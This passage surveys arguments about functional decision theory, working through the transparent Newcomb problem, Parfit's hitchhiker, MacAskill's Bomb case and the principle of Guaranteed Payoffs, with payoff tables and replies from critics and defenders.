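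The critic can still ask what determines which row applies, since the agent and her duplicate could be psychologically identical beforehand in either case. Near-copies already raise this difficulty, and the paradox adds nothing to it. The problem changes if someone tells the agent, before she chooses, that the duplicate has defected. The news is then part of the input to her function, and if the duplicate received no such news, the two are no longer computing the function on the same input.

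## Whether seeing the outcome makes it a different decision

When an agent learns that her duplicate has defected, the input to her function changes, and in functional decision theory (FDT) a different input means a different node. This rule is harder to apply when a predictor controls what the agent sees. The predictor can work out what she would do after seeing a certain outcome, then use that prediction to decide whether to bring the outcome about. If she does see the outcome, she is seeing the result of a prediction about the choice she is now making.

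### A million dollars in plain view

Yudkowsky and Soares discuss one such case, the transparent Newcomb problem, which they credit to Gary Drescher. Both boxes are transparent. The predictor, who is right 99% of the time, puts $1,000,000 in box B if and only if she predicts that the agent would leave the $1,000 behind on seeing both boxes full. The agent sees that both are full.

Causal decision theory (CDT) and evidential decision theory (EDT) both recommend taking both boxes, which yields $1,001,000 instead of $1,000,000. EDT recommends this because the agent's choice is no longer evidence about what box B contains.

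FDT recommends taking only box B. Fiona, the FDT agent, has one node for what her function returns when she sees a full box and another for what it returns when she sees an empty one. The sight of the full box tells her which node to set, but she doesn't use it to rule out an empty box. If she always takes the $1,000 when box B is empty, her options are worth:

- one-boxing on seeing a full box: 0.99 × $1,000,000 + 0.01 × $1,000 = $990,010
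- two-boxing on seeing a full box: 0.01 × $1,001,000 + 0.99 × $1,000 = $11,000

When an agent using functional decision theory imagines two-boxing in the transparent Newcomb problem, she imagines that box B is probably empty, even though she can see a million dollars in it. Yudkowsky and Soares's formula for this case conditions on her seeing a full box, but their calculation doesn't. If it did, two-boxing would come out $1,000 ahead.

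One of their arguments for this advice is that CDT and EDT agents would both bind themselves in advance to take one box. They think a rational agent should be able to act that way without the binding. They add that an EDT agent would pay for a blindfold. If the predictor takes the blindfold into account, she expects $990,000 when she can't see into box B and $11,000 when she can, so she would be willing to pay almost $979,000 to avoid learning what is in it.

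Schwarz calls FDT's advice in this problem insane. He compares it to a case in which someone can escape ruin by paying a blackmailer $1. According to FDT, she should refuse, because the blackmailer would probably have left her alone if she were the kind of person who refuses. Schwarz answers that she is already being blackmailed, and avoiding blackmail "isn't on the table".

### The hitchhiker in town

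Hebbar's hitchhiker, who has reached town and must decide whether to pay the driver who rescued her, faces the same problem. In Yudkowsky and Soares's version, the driver detects lies with 99% accuracy, the hitchhiker owes $1,000, and being left in the desert would cost her the equivalent of $1,000,000. They regard the two cases as equivalent, and the payoffs bear this out:

| | Transparent Newcomb | Parfit's hitchhiker |
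|---|---|---|
| The predictor helps, and the agent gives up $1,000 | $1,000,000 | −$1,000 |
| The predictor helps, and the agent keeps the $1,000 | $1,001,000 | $0 |
| The predictor doesn't help | $1,000 | −$1,000,000 |

Every payoff for the hitchhiker is $1,001,000 lower than the matching payoff in the transparent Newcomb problem, so the differences between the options are the same. Yet some philosophers would pay the driver and take both boxes. Yudkowsky and Soares suspect that the framing influences these philosophers, since a hitchhiker who refuses to pay betrays someone who saved her life.

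Only the two of Hebbar's four procedures that forget downstream observations lead the hitchhiker to pay. If she keeps the observation that she is in town, she takes the rescue for granted, and it is the only thing she could lose by refusing. If she forgets the observation, the rescue depends on her decision again:

- paying: 0.99 × −$1,000 + 0.01 × −$1,000,000 = −$10,990
- refusing: 0.99 × −$1,000,000 + 0.01 × $0 = −$990,000

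Hebbar also considers the view that the agent should pay only because of a commitment, either one she made or one she would have wanted to make. This view doesn't require her to forget anything. Forgetting the facts downstream of her decision also isn't always enough to make her pay. In a version of counterfactual mugging that replaces the coin toss with a digit of π, the digit isn't downstream of her decision, so she doesn't forget it. On Hebbar's version of FDT, she then refuses to pay unless she has a further commitment to ignore what she has learned about mathematics.

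### Bomb

In *A Critique of Functional Decision Theory*, MacAskill describes a case in which FDT's advice is much harder to accept. An agent must take one of two open boxes. Left contains a live bomb that will slowly burn her to death if she takes that box. Right is empty and costs $100 to take. A long-dead predictor simulated the agent to forecast her choice, and put a bomb in Left if and only if the forecast was Right. The predictor errs once in a trillion trillion cases. According to a note, the forecast was Right, which is why the bomb is in Left. The agent is the last person in the universe and will never face another predictor, so her choice can't benefit her later.

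Suppose for the moment that the forecast was about what she would do on seeing the bomb. If V is the value of her life in dollars, the two policies cost:

```
taking Left on seeing a bomb:   V / 10^24
taking Right on seeing a bomb:  about $100

Left is better in advance if V is less than 10^26
```

If she values her life at $10 million, a policy of taking Left costs her a tiny fraction of a cent on average. FDT therefore recommends Left, even though she can see the bomb.

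This advice depends on the predictor's extraordinary accuracy. If the predictor were right only 99% of the time, Left would be the better policy only for someone who valued her life at less than $9,900. One of MacAskill's readers adds that an agent who found herself in this situation would probably be misinformed about the predictor. If she values her life at $10 million, Right is the better policy if there is more than a one in 100,000 chance that the bomb would be there whatever she decided.

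Another reader thinks the case relies on people's poor judgement about tiny risks. Most people would refuse to press a button that paid $100 and had a one in a trillion trillion chance of burning them to death. The reader suggests replacing the bomb with a $1,000 fine. This makes FDT's advice less shocking, but the agent would still be accepting a fine she can see to save $100.

### Guaranteed Payoffs

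According to MacAskill, the agent doesn't need to calculate any of this once she has seen the bomb. Under his principle of Guaranteed Payoffs, an agent who is certain what state the world is in and what each option will bring her should take the option with the highest utility. In Bomb, that option is Right, which CDT and EDT also recommend. He adds that a similar principle could cover agents who are almost certain.

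Guaranteed Payoffs also requires the hitchhiker not to pay and the agent who sees a million dollars to take both boxes. In another example, from an editor of *Cheating Death in Damascus*, a good predictor offers an agent a bet on a fair coin, in which she wins $2 or loses $1. She can refuse to pay if she loses, but the predictor pays her winnings only if it forecasts that she would have paid a loss. An agent who pays her losses gains 50 cents per bet on average. An agent who follows Guaranteed Payoffs refuses to pay once she has lost, so she doesn't collect when she wins.

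MacAskill can accept these results because he evaluates acts and characters separately and sees no contradiction when the two evaluations differ. On a view he calls global CDT, the hitchhiker should be the kind of person who pays, since such people get rescued, but keeping the money is still the right act once she is in town.

Demski instead evaluates a choice by the probabilities that define the problem. He compares an agent whose policy is to take Left and who then sees a bomb to a gambler who loses a bet at excellent odds, since the loss doesn't show that the bet was a mistake. He also thinks that anyone who poses a decision problem should be able to say how agents come to face it, because this determines how likely each outcome was.

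MacAskill objects that this would require people to ignore what they learn. Suppose someone expects to prefer avocado sandwiches to hummus, but tastes both and prefers hummus. He says she should still choose avocado if her choice is judged by her original probabilities. Demski replies that, by those probabilities, her best policy is to choose whichever sandwich she turns out to like. In most situations, the best policy makes full use of new information. Bomb is an exception because what the agent would do on seeing a bomb affects whether there is one.

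### What the simulated agent saw

The conflict between act and policy depends on a detail that MacAskill doesn't specify, which is what the simulated agent saw. Suppose that she saw an empty Left box and no note. The forecast then depends on what the real agent would do if she saw no bomb. The sight of a bomb is a different input with its own node, and nothing she does at that node can affect the forecast. She has three policies to consider:

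| Policy | Expected cost |
|---|---|
| Take Left whatever she sees | V / 10²⁴ |
| Take Left if it is empty and Right if it contains a bomb | $100 / 10²⁴ |
| Take Right whatever she sees | $100 |

If she values her life at more than $100, the best policy is to take Left only when it is empty. If she sees a bomb, the predictor has made a rare mistake, and FDT, like CDT and EDT, recommends Right.

The 2026 proposal for pragmatic FDT distinguishes two kinds of predictor. A straight predictor forecasts what will actually happen and doesn't visibly change the situation in response. The predictor in the original Newcomb's problem is straight, because the agent can't see into box B. A counterfactual predictor works out what the agent would do in a situation that may never arise. The hitchhiker's driver is a counterfactual predictor, because while they are still in the desert he has to judge what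 she would do in town.

An honest predictor can't leave an informative note. The simulated agent has to read the same note as the real one, so the predictor must write it before she knows the simulation's result, which determines whether there is a bomb. Suppose instead that Left is closed and the predictor leaves every agent a note claiming it contains a bomb. Agents who take Left anyway will almost always find it empty. Guaranteed Payoffs doesn't apply to them, because they don't know whether the note is true. This version is close to the original Newcomb's problem, and someone who one-boxes there has the same reason to take Left here.

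With open boxes, a straight predictor faces a circular problem, as one of MacAskill's readers points out. To forecast the agent's choice, the predictor needs to know whether the agent will see a bomb, but that depends on the forecast. The table shows whether each forecast would turn out to be correct for each of the agent's possible policies:

| If Left contains a bomb, she takes | If Left is empty, she takes | Would a forecast of Left be correct? | Would a forecast of Right be correct? |
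|---|---|---|---|
| Left | Left | Yes | No |
| Left | Right | No | No |
| Right | Left | Yes | Yes |
| Right | Right | No | Yes |

If an agent takes Left only when it contains a bomb, any forecast of its choice will be wrong. Most people would instead take Left only when it is empty. Either forecast would then be correct, so the predictor's accuracy doesn't determine whether they will ever see a bomb.

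A counterfactual predictor avoids this circularity by predicting only what the agent would do if she saw a bomb. *Reframing LessWrong-style decision theory as commitment* (2026) uses this kind of predictor and replaces the $100 fee with a glitter bomb that takes hours to clean up. A real agent who sees the bomb now has the same input as the simulated one, so they share a node. If their function returns "Left", the predictor almost certainly leaves the box empty. This is the version in which FDT recommends taking a box that visibly contains a bomb.

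The proposal for pragmatic FDT compares this version to extortion. Suppose a hacker encrypts a company's data only if he expects the company to pay, because attacking a company that refuses costs him money. A company that always refuses will rarely be attacked, but it will lose its data if the hacker wrongly expects it to pay. The proposal treats that loss as a downside of a good policy, but doesn't claim that this settles whether refusing is rational after an attack.

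### An agent who may be the simulation

Some defenders of FDT deny that the agent knows the bomb is real. *Critiques of FDT Often Stem From Confusion About Newcomblike Problems* (2025) argues that if a simulation of her sees what she sees, she can't tell whether she is the real agent or the simulation. If so, she isn't certain what taking Left would do, and Guaranteed Payoffs doesn't apply.

But uncertainty alone doesn't make Left the better choice. Let *p* be the probability that the agent is real, and suppose she cares about what happens to the real person either way. If she is simulated, taking Left saves the real person $100. If she is real, taking Left kills her when she could have paid $100 to live. Left is therefore better only if *p* × *V* is less than $100, where *V* is the dollar value she places on the real person's life.

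The value of *p* depends on what she expects to do. An agent who will take Right sees a bomb both in the simulation and, almost always, in reality. For one who will take Left, there is a real bomb only if the predictor errs. If she gives equal weight to the real and the simulated observer whenever both see a bomb, the results are:

| What she expects to do | Probability that she is real | Left is better if |
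|---|---|---|
| Take Right | About 1/2 | V is less than about $200 |
| Take Left | About 1/10²⁴ | V is less than about 10²⁶ |

If she values her life at $10 million, she should take Right if she expects to take Right, and Left if she expects to take Left. A CDT agent could reason the same way, because the calculation uses only what her act would cause in each position. To settle on Left regardless of what she expects, she has to compare the two policies from the start, as FDT does when the real and simulated agents share a node.

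Bentham's Bulldog objects that he knows he isn't a simulated algorithm, because he is conscious. One possible answer is that any sufficiently accurate model of a conscious agent would also be conscious. Even if that is wrong, a faithful simulation would go through the same reasoning as the real agent. If the real agent concludes that she is conscious and therefore real, and takes Right for that reason, the simulation will return "Right" too.

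The reply also fails if the predictor doesn't use a simulation. One critic changes the case so that the predictor carefully analyses the agent's brain instead. The agent then has no reason to think she might be simulated, but FDT still recommends Left because the forecast depends on her function. FDT's argument for Left therefore can't rest on the possibility that she is the simulation.

In *Decisions are for making bad outcomes inconsistent* (2017), Soares offers a version of the reply that doesn't need a simulated person. The piece, published by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which supported the work on FDT, discusses XOR blackmail, where a homeowner who would refuse to pay receives the letter only if she has termites. Soares says that even with the letter in her hands, she should allow that she may not have received it, and act as if the predictor might only be imagining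 her world and her choice could make that world contradictory. If the predictor in Bomb were perfect, taking Left would make the scenario contradictory in the same way. But MacAskill's predictor can err, so a real agent could take Left and die.

Self-interest raises a different problem. A selfish agent might reason that if she is simulated, her choice doesn't matter to her because she will stop existing as soon as she makes it, whereas if she is real, taking Left will kill her. Right is then better however small the chance that she is real. One of MacAskill's readers points out that updateless decision theory (UDT) can't represent these preferences. It ranks whole histories of the world without marking which person in them is the agent, which in effect makes her care about her copies.

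Another reader replies that even a selfish person would want to bind herself to taking Left before she opened her eyes. The first reader accepts this but notes that she made no such commitment, and that once her eyes are open, taking Right seems rational given her values. The simulation reply therefore works only for an agent who cares what happens to the real person even if she is the simulation.

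### Sharing a node and judging a policy

Bomb involves two disputes that are easy to confuse. The first is whether the agent who sees the bomb shares a node with the process that produced the forecast. The second is whether to judge her choice by its results now that she has seen the bomb, or by how well her policy could have been expected to do before she saw it.

| What the forecast depended on | Is it the node she now controls? | Better act, given the bomb | Better policy on seeing a bomb |
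|---|---|---|---|
| Her genes | No | Right | Right |
| What she does on seeing Left empty | No | Right | Right |
| What she does on seeing the bomb | Yes | Right | Left |

MacAskill can take Right in every case without deciding which processes share a node. Someone who judges policies has to decide this, because a policy of taking Left is better only if the forecast depended on what the agent does when she sees the bomb.

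A shared node isn't enough to justify taking Left. In both of Hebbar's procedures, the same processes share the decision and the agent sets the shared output to "Left", but she expects to die if she keeps her observation of the bomb and to find an empty box if she forgets it.

One defender of FDT, in the discussion of *A Defense of Functional Decision Theory* (2021), says that Left is the correct decision but that he would take Right if he ever saw the bomb, because the predictor's model of him must already have chosen Right. This is a reasonable forecast. If half of all agents would take Left on seeing a bomb and half would take Right, nearly everyone who sees one belongs to the second half. But an agent who is still deliberating can't use the forecast as a reason to take Right. The simulated agent would reason the same way, so the agent would face the bomb and pay the $100 fee.

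*Reframing LessWrong-style decision theory as commitment* keeps the two disputes apart by proposing a separate "commitment theory", on which a rational agent should commit now to whatever she would have wanted to commit to in advance, even if the act later looks irrational. To know which commitments are worth making, she still has to work out separately what a similar agent would do in response. This helps explain why someone might take Left, but it gives no reason to an agent who sees the bomb without ever having made the commitment, even though FDT recommends Left to her too.
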